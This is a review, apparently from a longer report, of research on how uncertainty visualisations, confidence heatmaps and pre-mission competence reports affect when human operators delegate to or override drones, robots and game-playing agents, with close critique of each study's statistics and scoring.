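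Showing performance and uncertainty in separate panels keeps both maps clear, but the operator has to find each cell twice and remember its first colour while she looks for the second. Overlaying a texture, such as dots on the uncertain cells, removes the need to search twice but covers some of the colour. A bivariate map combines both quantities in one colour, for example with hue for performance and paleness for uncertainty.

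Experiments have found that people read a value and its uncertainty more accurately when a separate texture shows the uncertainty than when one colour blends the two. But Retchless (2012) found that people who can read the two separately may still ignore the uncertainty altogether when they make a decision. In *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (2020), Kale, Kay and Hullman tested eight chart designs with online participants and warn that designs that emphasise averages can lead people to overlook uncertainty. A map that shows expected performance in a strong colour, with faint dots on top for uncertainty, could have the same effect.

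A second layer also gives the operator more to read. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, expect workload to rise with the amount of information on a display. They suggest software can offset some of the extra work by calculating the chance of success so the operator doesn't have to.

For a single survey leg, uncertainty about the estimate shouldn't change who flies. If the engineers' best estimate is that the controller has an 88% chance of completing the leg, it should fly instead of an operator who completes 80%, whether the estimate rests on ten flights or a thousand. An operator who flies ten such cells by hand because the map marks them as uncertain will complete, on average, 0.8 fewer legs than the controller would. The second layer, which shows this uncertainty, is useful when she has time to order test flights, or when the same mistake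 in the model could affect many cells on her route.

### Palettes that merge uncertain colours

A bivariate map shows the most uncertain values in pale blended colours, which are hard to tell apart. In *Value-Suppressing Uncertainty Palettes*, Correll, Moritz and Heer (2018) proposed using fewer colours for these values. Their palettes show many levels of the data where uncertainty is low and merge neighbouring levels as uncertainty rises, until the most uncertain places all share one colour.

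*Variance suppressing uncertainty palette*, a version written in the statistical language R, starts with one colour at the highest level of uncertainty and doubles the number at each step down. It also makes the uncertain colours paler and greyer. Four levels give 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 colours, compared with 16 for a conventional map with four levels of each quantity. For the drone, the designer might set the levels like this:

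| Standard deviation of the estimate | Number of colours | Boundaries between colours |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 points | 8 | Every 12.5 points |
| 5 to 10 points | 4 | 25%, 50% and 75% |
| 10 to 20 points | 2 | 50% |
| Over 20 points | 1 | None |

The pasture and the ravine, which engineers know well, keep clearly different colours. The quarry turns grey, so the operator can't mistake its 70% for a measured success rate.

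Equal steps are a problem, though, because none of the boundaries falls at the operator's own 80% threshold. Even at the lowest level of uncertainty, the trees at 87% share a colour with any cell at 76%, although she should hand over the trees and fly the other cell herself. A designer could put the first split at 80% and then divide the range on either side, so that the difference between "hand over" and "fly by hand" would be the last to disappear as uncertainty rose.

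Correll, Moritz and Heer tested their palettes online against traditional bivariate maps. Participants had to find particular values on the map in one task and make predictions in another. The researchers also varied whether the colours were continuous or in classes, and whether the legend was a square or a wedge. People who used the new palettes gave more weight to uncertainty when they made decisions.

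The palettes encourage caution by removing information, so the change in behaviour isn't necessarily an improvement. With a standard deviation of 15 points, cells at 60% and 88% look the same, so the operator can't tell that the controller is probably worse than she is in the 60% cell and better in the 88% cell. If she responds by flying both herself, she will probably make the wrong choice in the 88% cell. The palettes are better suited to a planner who can send the drone elsewhere than to one who has to choose a pilot for every cell.

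### Liking a map, reading it and deciding with it

Researchers can ask people which map they prefer, check whether they read its values correctly, or score the decisions they make with it. A map can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, Retchless's result suggests that people may read an uncertainty layer correctly and then not use it. The experiments below test how people read maps of terrain and natural hazards and what they decide with them, but none includes an autonomous controller that a participant could override.

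Wilkening and Fabrikant (2011) asked participants to decide which of six marked helicopter landing sites had a slope below 14%. Some maps had only contour lines, some added light or dark hill shading, and some added coloured slope classes. Participants performed best with the coloured classes and also felt safest using them. They did better under moderate time pressure than under low pressure, and worst under high pressure.

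Mapmakers' preferences are a poorer guide to which design works best. *Evaluating the impact of visualization of wildfire hazard upon decision-making under uncertainty* (Cheong et al., 2016) tested five map designs and a text description on 180 people in three increasingly difficult experiments, with rewards for good performance. When participants had time to think, the design made little difference. Under time pressure, they did best with a spectral scale, which runs through the colours of the rainbow, even though other maps were more carefully designed. The choice of design might therefore matter more for an operator who has to consult the map in flight than for one who studies it at her desk before the mission.

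In the wider research, some experiments have found that showing uncertainty makes decisions more accurate, and others have found no change. Kinkeldey, MacEachren and Schiewe reviewed user studies of maps that show uncertainty in 2014 and concluded that the studies differed too much to support firm generalisations.

### Choosing a landing site

Korporaal, Ruginski and Fabrikant (2020), in *Effects of Uncertainty Visualization on Map-Based Decision Making Under Time Pressure*, asked 34 people, not recruited for any relevant background, to imagine they were Swiss rescue pilots. Each participant saw 16 maps of mountain terrain, coloured by slope steepness and marked with six possible landing sites, and had to choose a safe site as close as possible to the person in distress. Slopes of up to 10 degrees were ideal, those between 10 and 15 degrees were acceptable, and anything steeper was unsuitable.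 Sites also had to be far enough from cables and ski lifts.

On half the maps, black dots marked areas where the slope was especially uncertain and might belong to the next class up or down. The researchers chose dots over hatching after a pilot study with 11 people, who answered slightly faster with dots and commented more favourably on them. In the main experiment, half the participants had 25 seconds for each map and the others had no time limit.

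The dots had no clear effect on accuracy. Participants chose a correct site 88.5% of the time with dots and 90.4% without. But the maps offered two kinds of correct site, one with an ideal slope and one closer to the victim with an acceptable slope. Participants chose the farther, flatter site 61.7% of the time with dots and 30.6% without. They were also slightly less confident with dots. Participants without a time limit took about four seconds longer with the dotted maps but were no more accurate.

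Korporaal and colleagues attribute the preference for flatter sites to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Loss aversion may contribute, but sensible caution would lead to the same choices. By their own account, an acceptable slope in a dotted area had a one-in-three chance of being too steep to land on, while an ideal slope stayed suitable even if it was one class steeper than shown. Participants were also told in the instructions that safety came first.

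The scoring could not detect this benefit because it counted both sites as correct. If the closer site was equally uncertain on the maps without dots, about 23% of the participants choosing between these two sites would have landed on an unsuitable slope without dots, and about 13% with them. An experiment on confidence maps would have the same problem if it counted delegating to the controller as correct whenever the controller's success rate exceeded some minimum.

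The time limit did not raise participants' reported stress, so the experiment is weak evidence about decisions in a real emergency. Korporaal and colleagues also point out that real pilots might use the maps differently, and that they tested only one texture, which showed whether the slope was uncertain but not by how much.

Avoiding uncertain places can also be a mistake. Hope and Hunter (2007) found that people choosing an airport site favoured areas where the soil data were certain, often even when the soil there was poor. In Kübler's 2016 study, by contrast, participants choosing a house more often picked one in an uncertain area. Korporaal and colleagues suggest that people may weigh uncertainty differently when lives are at stake than when they hope to make a profit. If so, operators might respond differently to the same confidence map during a rescue than during a photographic survey.

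### When a boundary looks like the edge of danger

Hurricane forecasts often show a cone that widens along the storm's expected path. The cone covers about 66% of the possible tracks, so about one storm in three should leave it. Yet many people see no risk to places just outside the cone. Korporaal and colleagues cite Cox, House and Lindell (2013), Ruginski and colleagues (2016) and Padilla and colleagues (2017) as evidence for this "inside-outside" habit.

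A green area on a confidence map has the same kind of edge. If the boundary is at 90%, an operator might watch the drone closely in a cell at 89% and look away in one at 91%, although she should expect the controller to fail on 11 of 100 legs in the first and 9 of 100 in the second.

Sonar planners draw a similar edge when they mark a detection range as a circle. If several ships share sonar signals, however, detection depends on a target's heading as well as its distance, because a ship or submarine usually reflects more sound from its side than from its bow or stern. A target inside the circle may therefore escape detection. The circle shows how well a sensor should perform, so it is closer to a confidence map than to a world-belief map, such as the display described by Kirschenbaum et al. (2014), in which shading shows where another submarine may be.

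Designers have tried to soften such edges. On a phone's map, the border of the blue circle around the user's position represents a confidence interval, which many people misunderstand. *Where Are You?* compares this circle with a blurred spot that shows the full range of likely positions. For hurricanes, forecasters can draw many possible tracks instead of one cone, and Gardony et al. report that this helps people judge the risk better. They also suggest hypothetical outcome plots, which show one possible outcome after another. On the drone map, each frame could show one simulated mission, with failed legs in black. A ravine cell would turn black in about six frames out of ten, and a pasture cell in about three out of a hundred. The operator would see failures in green areas too, but she would have to watch for some time to tell 87% from 97%.

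A map that changes gradually from low to high can make people more cautious than its designer intends. *Volcanic hazard map visualisation affects cognition and crisis decision-making* reports on 81 people near a volcano in New Zealand who used maps of a hypothetical eruption while researchers tracked their eye movements. Gradual maps could make the threat seem greater than maps with separate hazard areas did, and could lead to more risk-averse decisions under pressure. People could also pay limited attention to the gradual maps. Those who already thought the risk was high looked less at the map's content with either design. An operator who already distrusts the controller might likewise spend little time on a confidence map, even if it could change her mind.

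### When doubt spreads to the whole map

Showing uncertainty on a map can also make readers more likely to doubt the data. ASU News' *Showing uncertainty should build trust* (2026) describes an Arizona State University study that found this effect when participants looked at maps of the United States on topics such as crime, housing and health.

Chen and colleagues argue that people should trust an unreliable system less when a display reveals more about it. On a confidence map, the doubt should fall mainly on the places that warrant it. If dots over the quarry make the operator doubt the quarry's 70%, the map has worked. If they also make her doubt the 97% over the pasture, she may fly 64 cells by hand that the controller would have flown better, and lose about 11 legs. An experimenter would have to ask her about individual cells or watch which ones she hands over, because asking how far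 she trusts the whole map would not distinguish these two reactions.

Operators also need to know when their own reading of the map is likely to be wrong. *Visualization of Uncertainty Aids Spatial Judgments but Fails to Improve Metacognitive Efficiency* (2017) tested this with a spatial judgement task. Showing uncertainty slightly improved people's judgements. It also slightly improved their ability to tell good judgements from bad ones, but no more than would be expected from the improvement in the judgements themselves. An operator with such a map might choose slightly better and still judge poorly which choices to check with a colleague.

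## What happened when robot and drone operators were given heatmaps?

The people who read terrain and hazard maps in the experiments above were not supervising a machine. Other researchers gave heatmaps, which colour each place by a value, to people working with drones or watching a game-playing program. Most of these maps showed something other than the system's competence, such as where a mine or a missing person might be. The studies are therefore better evidence of how people use a coloured map than of whether it helps them take over from the system at the right time.

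### A heatmap against arrows

Tabrez, Luebbers and Hayes (2022), in *Descriptive and Prescriptive Visual Guidance to Improve Shared Situational Awareness*, turned the computer game Minesweeper into a search on foot. Each of 19 participants wore an augmented-reality headset, which adds images to the wearer's view of the room, and searched a nine-by-five grid of boxes for four hidden mines. On each turn, they moved one square or opened the box where they stood, which defused any mine inside. A virtual drone flew three squares per turn and checked them with a sensor that gave a false alarm on 10% of empty squares and missed 1% of mines.

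Everyone played three rounds. In one, arrows showed which way to go and a pin marked the next box to open. In another, a heatmap coloured each square by the probability that it held a mine, from dark purple for low to bright yellow for high. The final round combined the two.

| Average result | Arrows | Heatmap | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 253 s | 297 s | 237 s |
| Time per move | 8.6 s | 10.4 s | 8.7 s |
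| Trust ranking (3 = most trusted) | 1.32 | 2.16 | 2.52 |
| Moves that followed the recommendation | 83% | none given | 78% |

Participants finished significantly faster with the heatmap and arrows together than with the heatmap alone. But the combined round always came last, so practice in the first two rounds may explain part of the gain. The order of the other two rounds varied, which makes their comparison fairer. Each move took significantly longer with the heatmap than with the arrows, probably because participants had to work out a route themselves, but total time did not differ significantly. Most participants solved the puzzle within a few moves of the shortest solution, which left little room for any display to improve their choices.

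Participants could follow the arrows quickly but trusted them least. The arrows sometimes reversed direction after a new sensor reading, and participants who had no heatmap couldn't see why. Participants also tended to rate the arrows as more stressful and cumbersome than the heatmap, though this difference fell just short of significance. Tabrez and colleagues had expected the heatmap to be more tiring. Some participants missed changes on the heatmap because the squares were outside their field of view, a problem that a map on a single screen would avoid.

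The evidence on independent judgement is weaker. Adding the heatmap lowered the share of moves that followed the arrows from 83% to 78%, which could easily be chance. Many of the departures were needless box openings, especially early in a round. When the researchers left those out and counted only whether participants kept to the recommended path, the share fell from 90% without the heatmap to 83% with it, but the difference was still not quite significant.

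With arrows alone, participants who followed the advice more closely needed fewer moves (a correlation of −0.49). With both displays the correlation was only −0.11, and Tabrez and colleagues suggest that departing from the advised path may be acceptable when people have more information. That is plausible, but with so few participants the two correlations don't differ reliably. If the two rounds are treated as independent samples, a gap this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. A stronger test would check whether participants followed the drone's advice more often when it was good than when it was poor.

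Tabrez and colleagues also observed that some people trusted the arrows too much and others too little, and that the heatmap often made their behaviour more moderate. But moderate trust can still be badly calibrated. If a drone's advice is nearly always right, an operator who follows it only half the time trusts it too little.

The Minesweeper heatmap is a world-belief map, although one participant liked it because "you could see how confident the system was in its choices". That is partly right, since a square near 50% does show that the estimate is uncertain. But the map can't show whether the sensor's actual error rates match those used in the calculation. With four mines in 45 squares, each square starts with about a 9% chance of holding a mine. One alarm raises it to 49%, and a second to 91%. If the sensor in fact gave false alarms on 40% of empty squares, perhaps because of scrap metal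 under the floor, the square would still turn bright yellow after two alarms, but its true chance would be only 37%. A confidence map would have to mark where the sensor has this problem.

### More trust or better-placed trust?

*Fostering Trust Through User Interface Design in Multi-Drone Search and Rescue* (Ahlskog, Bahodi and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of ten professional drone operators from the Swedish police, sea rescue and similar organisations. They averaged about ten years' experience in search and rescue. In a video call, each operator supervised two simulated missions of about ten minutes in which several drones looked for a missing person. Both missions showed the drones' flight paths, and one also showed a heatmap from a lost-person model, which estimates where someone is likely to be from their last known position and past incidents. The heatmap was also a world-belief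 map.

According to the abstract, cognitive load was lower and trust was higher with the heatmap. On the workload questionnaire, the highest overall score fell from 81 to 63 out of 100 and the lowest from 40 to 38, but the study reports no significance test for workload. It also describes the heatmap mission as slightly more mentally demanding in one sentence and slightly less demanding in another. Participants found the heatmap mission less frustrating.

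The evidence that the heatmap changed trust is no stronger. The questionnaire had four statements each on the system's ability, integrity and benevolence (whether it seems to act in the user's interest). Ahlskog and colleagues tested the 12 statements separately, and only one, about benevolence, changed significantly (p = 0.015). If the heatmap had no effect, 12 independent tests would produce at least one result below 0.05 about 46% of the time. Ratings of ability did not change, which is reasonable because a model of where lost people go does not include how well drones search.

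Even a large rise in trust would not have shown that trust was better calibrated. For that, the system's competence has to vary. Here is how two hypothetical heatmaps might affect trust, on a seven-point scale, in drones that search well and drones that search badly:

| Display | Trust in good drones | Trust in bad drones | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap A | 5 | 5 | 5 |
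| Heatmap B | 6 | 2 | 4 |

Ahlskog and colleagues varied the heatmap but not how well the drones searched, so their study can't distinguish a heatmap that makes people trust every drone more, including those they shouldn't, from one that helps them tell good drones from bad but leaves average trust unchanged. If an experimenter tested only good drones, both kinds of map would raise trust. If they tested only bad drones, the first kind would raise trust and the second would lower it, and the experimenter might wrongly choose the first because it raised trust.

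Participants also could not show calibrated trust by taking over, because they could order an emergency landing or abort the mission but not fly a drone by hand. Several asked for more control, for instance to stop a drone over a possible sighting. One wanted to begin the search at the most likely spot on the heatmap, but the drones swept the area in parallel lines and the software did not let operators change that plan.

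The researchers also paused the missions and asked participants what was happening. They asked only one question about the heatmap, which was how many drones were flying over it, and just 20% of the answers were correct. Participants may have struggled because they were tracking several drones at once, rather than because the colours were hard to read, and the researchers did not ask what the colours meant. Some participants said they found it hard to attend to the heatmap when a drone was failing, which is when an operator would most need a confidence map.

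### Maps of the swarm and of the operator's wishes

A heatmap can also show a system's state without showing how well it performs. In *Designing a User-Centered Interaction Interface for Human–Swarm Teaming* (Divband Soorati, Clark and colleagues, 2021), the colours represented how densely drones filled each part of the sky. The 100 online participants watched two 35-second videos of the same kind of 50-drone swarm, shown first as individual dots and then as a heatmap. They had no task and did not control the drones.

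Participants rated the heatmap higher for usability (36.8 against 31.9) and acceptance (34.6 against 29.7), although everyone saw it second, which may have influenced the ratings. When asked which display they would prefer, 79 participants chose the heatmap for larger swarms and 72 chose it when time was short, but 74 preferred dots for detecting errors. This makes sense, because one drone drifting off course is easy to see as a dot but barely changes the average density of a region. An operator who may have to take over needs to notice such a drone, so the heatmap could be the wrong display for her even though it was more popular. The study did not test whether people found more errors with dots.

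Divband Soorati and colleagues then built an interface with two heatmaps, which they call a belief map and a confidence map. The confidence map shows the swarm's confidence in its information about each cell. The value rises when a drone visits and falls as the information ages, so a low value is a reason to send a drone there for a fresh look. The survey drone's map shows competence instead, so the ravine's 40% is a reason not to leave the controller in charge there.

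Fifteen computer scientists tried the interface on a simulated disaster whose location changed. In one task they clicked on cells for the swarm to explore, and in the other they directed drones one at a time. Both methods gave a more accurate picture of the disaster than the swarm produced on its own, and the two were almost equally accurate. Divband Soorati and colleagues argue that directing single drones takes much more mental effort. This is likely with a large swarm, but they report no measurement of workload or trust. The experiment suggests that people can use a map of missing information to direct a search, but it doesn't show whether they can use a map of weak performance to decide when to fly.

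A third kind of heatmap shows the software's estimate of what the operator wants. Ray, Pandey and Ahmed (2026), in *Data sparse inference of operator spatial reward models in uncertain environments*, tested one with ten public-safety experts with a median of 13.5 years' experience. The scenario was a search for an overdue backpacker across 39 square kilometres of Colorado wilderness. On a tablet, participants drew areas on a map, marked points to visit or avoid, and gave instructions such as "go north of the neighborhood". The software combined these inputs with data on trails, streams and tree cover to estimate how much each place mattered to the operator, and displayed larger circles for places of greater interest.

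Participants could compare these circles with their intentions and correct any misunderstanding. One participant revised their inputs 17 times. The map therefore helps with one of FaMSeC's five factors, alignment with the user's intent. But a drone that has correctly registered the operator's intent to search a ravine can still fly badly there.

Ray and colleagues compared their method with one that infers an operator's interests from example flight paths. When participants chose between pairs of routes, their method matched 57% of the choices and the other matched 49%, which is not a significant difference. Their method had a significantly lower average error when participants rated the importance of 21 places (0.025 against 0.062). It also took under 2 seconds instead of 14, and needed less than 2% as many marked points.

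The error on the 21 places is hard to interpret, because the formula divides each squared gap between the software's rating and the participant's by the variance the software reports, a measure of its uncertainty. A squared gap of 1 counts as 0.1 if the variance is 10, but 0.025 if the variance is 40. Software can therefore lower its error by reporting a higher variance, even if its ratings are no closer to the participant's. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that differences in how the two methods treat uncertainty may explain the result.

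Their software also computes an uncertainty for each place, but the researchers left it off the display to avoid overloading the operator. As a result, she can't tell whether a small circle marks a place she has shown no interest in or one the software has too little information about. Participants gave the interface a usability score of 73 out of 100, where 68 is about average, and the lowest-scoring item was their confidence in using it. The researchers did not measure trust or fly an aircraft, and they had no comparison group without the heatmap, so the study can't show what the heatmap contributed.

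### Showing how well a game-playing agent performs

The closest thing to a confidence map in these studies comes from a video game. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Druce, Harradon and Tittle, 2019) examines a neural network that plays Amidar, an Atari game in which the player collects points along a network of lines while avoiding enemies. The neural network often looked skilful, for example by seeming to hide until enemies had passed. But it played worse on average when the researchers removed a single enemy, which should have made the game easier. A spectator who mistook the hiding for strategy would trust the neural network in situations where it was about to fail.

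To prevent this, Druce and colleagues gave viewers a graph, a written explanation of the graph, and a set of "what if" pictures. The graph traced two quantities as the game went on:

- Value estimate error is the total gap, over the rest of the game, between the future reward that the network predicted and the reward it then earned.
- Distance to the nearest training sample measures how unfamiliar the current situation is. The software compares the network's internal representation of that situation with those of its training examples and takes the closest match.

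Neither quantity exactly measures competence. If the network predicts that it will earn 20 more points and earns 20, its error is zero, although it is playing badly. If it predicts 500 and earns 400, its error is large, although it is playing much better. The first quantity is therefore closer to model calibration, and the second to epistemic uncertainty. A live display can't show the error because the software has to finish the game to compute it. Druce and colleagues propose using the error accumulated so far instead. A pre-mission map would not have this problem, since engineers could take the error from finished simulated runs.

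The three "what if" pictures are more like cells on a confidence map, because each shows a state close to the current game, coloured by how well the network is expected to perform there. Each makes one change, either adding a line to the board, showing a line as already filled in, or putting the player in a different position. A green border means that the network would earn more than 75% of its average reward in unaltered games, and a red border means that it would earn less. Because the threshold depends on the network's own average, green could still mean a poor game for a network that usually plays badly. An operator deciding whether to take over would need to compare the network's expected performance with her own.

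The experiment had 18 participants in two groups, one with the explanations and one without. All watched three versions of the network play, each trained on a different form of the game. They then filled in questionnaires with five-point scales and used 36 still pictures from games to predict how well each version would do.

| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations | Reported p-value |
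|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 2.60 | 3.32 | 0.058 |
| Acceptance | 2.67 | 4.02 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy of predictions | Slightly lower | Slightly higher | Inconclusive |

According to the abstract, trust and acceptance both showed a statistically significant increase, but the increase in trust was not significant by the study's own test (p = 0.058). That p-value matches a one-sided test, which can detect only an increase. A two-sided test on the same figures would give about 0.12.

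The significant result was for acceptance, measured by agreement with statements such as that the interface would help people understand how the player performs in different conditions. Participants would naturally agree more with that statement about an interface designed to explain performance than about one that showed only the game. The trust questionnaire mixed statements about the player with statements about the interface, so a higher score need not mean more trust in the player. One statement concerned calibration, namely whether participants could judge when to trust the player, but the study reports only the average for the whole questionnaire.

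The prediction task is the better test of the display, since someone who understands where the network is weak should be able to foresee its failures. Druce and colleagues had expected a clear improvement. They conclude that participants may not have understood the system's behavior much better, although the explanation group had about 15 minutes of training with the display and the other group had less than five minutes of training. The study had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate benefit. Even so, it is concerning that the explanation group gave higher ratings but showed little improvement in prediction. For a network this fragile, a good display should lower trust in unfamiliar situations, and a rise in average trust could mean that viewers found the display reassuring. Participants also could not take the controls, so the study provides no evidence about overrides.

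### The missing test

No known experiment has given operators a map of model confidence itself, though one may exist. The closest evidence for robots involves a report rather than a map. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) found that telling operators about a robot's competence before a task aligned their trust with that competence.

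A direct test would have to measure trust in the map separately from trust in the controller. *Tele-Traversability* (2026), a paper on remotely operated ground robots, similarly proposes separate estimates of an operator's trust in the robot's reading of terrain, its display of uncertainty and its interventions. On the survey mission, an operator who believes the map's 40% figure for the ravine should distrust the controller there. A questionnaire that measured only her trust in "the system" would combine the two.

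The test would also need a controller that does poorly in places that don't look difficult. Even without a map, many operators would take over in a wooded ravine. Suppose experimenters give some participants a second controller that completes 95% of legs in the ravine and in 60 pasture cells, but 40% in the other 20 pasture cells, where the grass causes camera errors. An operator who follows an accurate map will fly those 20 cells by hand and can expect to complete 92 legs, as with the first controller. An operator who ignores the map and takes over in the ravine can expect to complete 81, fewer than the 84 that the controller would complete alone. With the first controller, both operators would have scored 92, and the experimenters could not have told which had used the map.

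## Does a confidence report before the mission change what operators delegate and override?

A pre-mission report gives an operator one rating for a whole task, such as "good confidence", instead of a colour for each place on a map. Several experiments have tested whether people who see such a report make better use of a robot. Most come from a group at the University of Colorado Boulder, where researchers also developed outcome assessment, the score on which the reports are based.

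### Sending a truck past a gang

To study delegation on its own, Israelsen and colleagues turned their driverless doughnut truck scenario into an online task. They recruited 255 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short paid jobs. Participants looked at road maps showing the truck's destination and the starting points of the truck and the motorcycle gang, and decided for each of 30 deliveries whether to send the truck or cancel. Some participants also saw an outcome assessment, a rating of the truck's planner (the solver-quality score), or both, while a control group saw neither.

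Participants could not steer the truck or call it back, so the study covers delegation but not override. McGinley and Ahmed, in *Toward Transparent Communication of Machine Self-Confidence for Uncertain Decision-Making*, explain that keeping the choice this simple reduced other influences on trust and made it easier for non-experts to understand.

A successful delivery earned 1 point, a capture cost 1 point, and a cancelled delivery cost 0.25. If the truck's chance of success is p, sending it is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average. Sending therefore beats cancelling when

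2p − 1 > −0.25, or p > 0.375

A participant should therefore have sent the truck even on some deliveries that would probably fail. At p = 0.45, sending loses 0.10 points on average and cancelling loses 0.25. If the truck's possible gains and losses are the same size, its outcome score on the scale from −1 to 1 is also 2p − 1, so sending and cancelling break even at a score of −0.25. Participants who cancelled because the score was slightly negative were too cautious.

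A good report could be worth a lot under these rules. Suppose the truck has an 80% chance of success on 15 of the maps and a 10% chance on the other 15. The expected scores are then:

| Policy | Expected score over 30 deliveries |
|---|---|
| Cancel every delivery | −7.5 |
| Send the truck every time | −3 |
| Send it only on the 15 easy maps | 5.25 |

The researchers expected the reports to raise scores and trust and to speed up decisions. According to McGinley and Ahmed, the reports had a strong positive effect on the total score, a weaker positive effect on reported trust, and a negligible effect on decision time. Israelsen and colleagues add that participants who saw both ratings did significantly better than the other groups. One possible reason is that outcome assessment assumes the truck has a good plan. If the planner is weak, the truck may do worse than its outcome score suggests,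 and the planner's rating warns participants of this.

Israelsen and colleagues see the small rise in trust as a sign of good calibration, because the deliveries were difficult and a large rise would have been unjustified. That is reasonable, but mild reassurance could also produce a small average rise. The higher scores are better evidence, but if the control group cancelled too often, any message that encouraged people to send more trucks could also have raised them. In the example above, a participant who switches from always cancelling to always sending gains 4.5 points without learning to tell an easy map from a hard one.

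A comparison group with random ratings would help settle this, because random ratings can reassure people but can't help them choose which deliveries to send. The Boulder group's later experiment with a simulated robot included random reports.

### A robot that participants could take over

In the grid-world study of March 2022, Conlon and colleagues asked 155 Mechanical Turk participants to get a simulated robot across a grid about 30 squares long and 7 high. Participants could switch between manual and automatic control at any time, or abort the task. Driving into a crater ended the task in either mode. Debris made the robot slip into a random neighbouring square, but only in automatic mode. The screen showed only the goal, the robot's immediate surroundings and the areas it had already explored.

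Participants with a report saw a sentence such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal." The possible levels were very bad, bad, fair, good and very good. Conlon and colleagues varied two things between participants:

- **Reports.** Informed reports came from an outcome assessment of 100 simulated crossings. Random reports showed one of the five levels by chance.
- **Driving.** The good driver always followed its plan. The poor driver followed the plan half the time and otherwise chose one of four directions at random, so it took the planned step 62.5% of the time.

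Each participant kept the same kind of report and the same driver throughout, without knowing which they had. Everyone also did a set of crossings with no report, as a baseline. Before the experiment, participants took a short quiz and had one practice round. The practice robot was always a good driver, so people who then got the poor driver may have started with too much trust.

The informed reports may also have overstated how well the poor driver would do, because the researchers may have used the same simulations for both drivers. The study's description has the 100 simulations following the robot's plan and doesn't mention the poor driver's random moves.

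### What the bonus rewarded

Each task started with 5 bonus points. Failing cost all 5, aborting cost 3, and each manual move cost 0.1. If a crossing takes 30 moves, a participant could expect the following:

| Choice | Expected points |
|---|---|
| Drive the whole way by hand and succeed | 5 − 30 × 0.1 = 2 |
| Abort at the start | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| Leave the robot in control, with chance of success p | 5p |
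| Take over for 10 moves near debris and succeed | 5 − 10 × 0.1 = 4 |

If manual driving always succeeds, using automatic control for the whole crossing is worth more on average when its chance of success, p, is above 40% (5p > 2). Aborting at the start is worth as much as a flawless manual crossing and takes only one click. If the manual route needs more than 30 moves, aborting is worth more.

Backing out therefore carried a fairly small penalty in both experiments. On a scale where a failure scores 0 and a success scores 100, cancelling the truck scored 37.5 and aborting the robot's crossing scored 40. When an aircraft might crash, failure can be much worse than backing out. If a delivery earns 1 point, a crash loses 100 and staying at home scores 0, the operator should fly the aircraft only when its chance of success is above 100/101, or about 99%. She would need a report that distinguishes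 98% from 99.5%, and neither experiment tested whether people can use differences that small.

### Fewer failures and more aborts

Participants failed significantly less often with informed reports than with no report. They also aborted more often when they had a report, and Conlon and colleagues suggest this may be because participants could infer from it how hard the task was. The bonus also made aborting attractive, since a participant gained 2 points by aborting early instead of failing, even though the robot still didn't reach its goal. The drop in failures therefore doesn't show that completed crossings rose by the same amount.

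Conlon and colleagues report an effect size of 0.22, measured by Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. For a comparison of two groups, V is √(χ²/n), where χ² is the test statistic and n the number of observations. Their figures give √(19.8 / 904) = 0.15 instead, which is small by the usual conventions. The report helped, but how well the robot drove affected the outcome more, with V = √(164.0 / 1,237) = 0.36 for a good driver compared with a poor one.

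The test also treats all 904 crossings as independent, although each participant made about eight crossings over the whole experiment. Crossings by the same person tend to have similar results, so the evidence is weaker than the test suggests. The result would still be significant unless this repetition reduced the effective sample size by about 70%.

### Who did the driving

To measure reliance, Conlon and colleagues compared the number of moves made by the robot and by the participant:

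control proportion = (robot's moves − participant's moves) / (robot's moves + participant's moves)

The result is 1 if the robot makes every move and −1 if the participant does. With 24 robot moves and 6 manual moves, it is (24 − 6) / 30 = 0.6.

Participants did significantly more of the driving after "bad" or "very bad" reports than after "good" or "very good" ones. When the researchers combined informed and random reports, "fair" was grouped with "good" and "very good". Labels within the same group did not differ significantly, so participants seem to have treated the five levels much like two. Two levels are enough for choosing between two drivers if the dividing line is in the right place.

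The cutoff between "bad" and "fair" was a score of −0.25. The robot earned 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 100 for falling into a crater, and lost 1 for each move. A successful crossing of 30 moves therefore earned about 70 points, and a fall halfway across lost about 115. Under the outcome-assessment formula given earlier, the cutoff score corresponds to a success rate of about 50%. The break-even rate was 40%, so someone who took over after every "bad" report would have been only slightly too cautious.

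The fit would be much worse under other scoring rules. If operators lost 0.15 points per manual move instead of 0.1, a manual crossing would be worth only half a point, and they would score better on average by leaving the robot in control whenever its chance of success was above 10%. That would include nearly every "bad" robot, though the word on the screen would be the same.

The same score can also be reported with a different word. A score of −0.22 counted as "fair" in the grid-world study, but would count as "bad" under the slightly different boundaries that Conlon and colleagues used in their 2024 work on reassessment during a task. Participants behaved differently when given "fair" reports than when given "bad" ones, so a small shift in the boundary could change whether the operator drives.

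Participants still sometimes used automatic control after "bad" and "very bad" reports, and Conlon and colleagues suggest investigating whether people are biased towards automation. But participants could see debris when the robot came near it, so they may have sensibly let the robot drive over clear ground and taken over only when they saw trouble. That strategy earns 4 points in the bonus table, twice as many as driving the robot themselves the whole way. Control proportion can't distinguish this strategy from bias, because it is measured over the whole crossing and doesn't show where people took over.

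### Following reports that meant nothing

Conlon and colleagues also observed that participants tended to follow the report whether or not it was accurate. They base this on the analysis that combined informed and random reports. Random reports seem to have made up about half of those reports, so the informed ones alone are unlikely to explain the pattern. A separate analysis of the random reports would have been more convincing.

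Participants would have had difficulty discovering that their reports were random. Most seem to have had only about four crossings with a report, and a good robot can fail or a poor one succeed by luck. They therefore couldn't conclude much from seeing a failure after a report of "good confidence".

Suppose the robot has an 80% chance of success on half the crossings and a 10% chance on the other half. A success earns 5 points, a failure earns 0, and driving by hand earns 2. A participant with accurate reports leaves the robot in control on the easy crossings and drives on the hard ones, for an average of 3 points. Without reports, the best plan is to leave the robot in control every time, for an average of 2.25. If the reports are random and the participant takes over on "bad" and "very bad", which come up 40% of the time, the average is 0.6 × 2.25 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.15.

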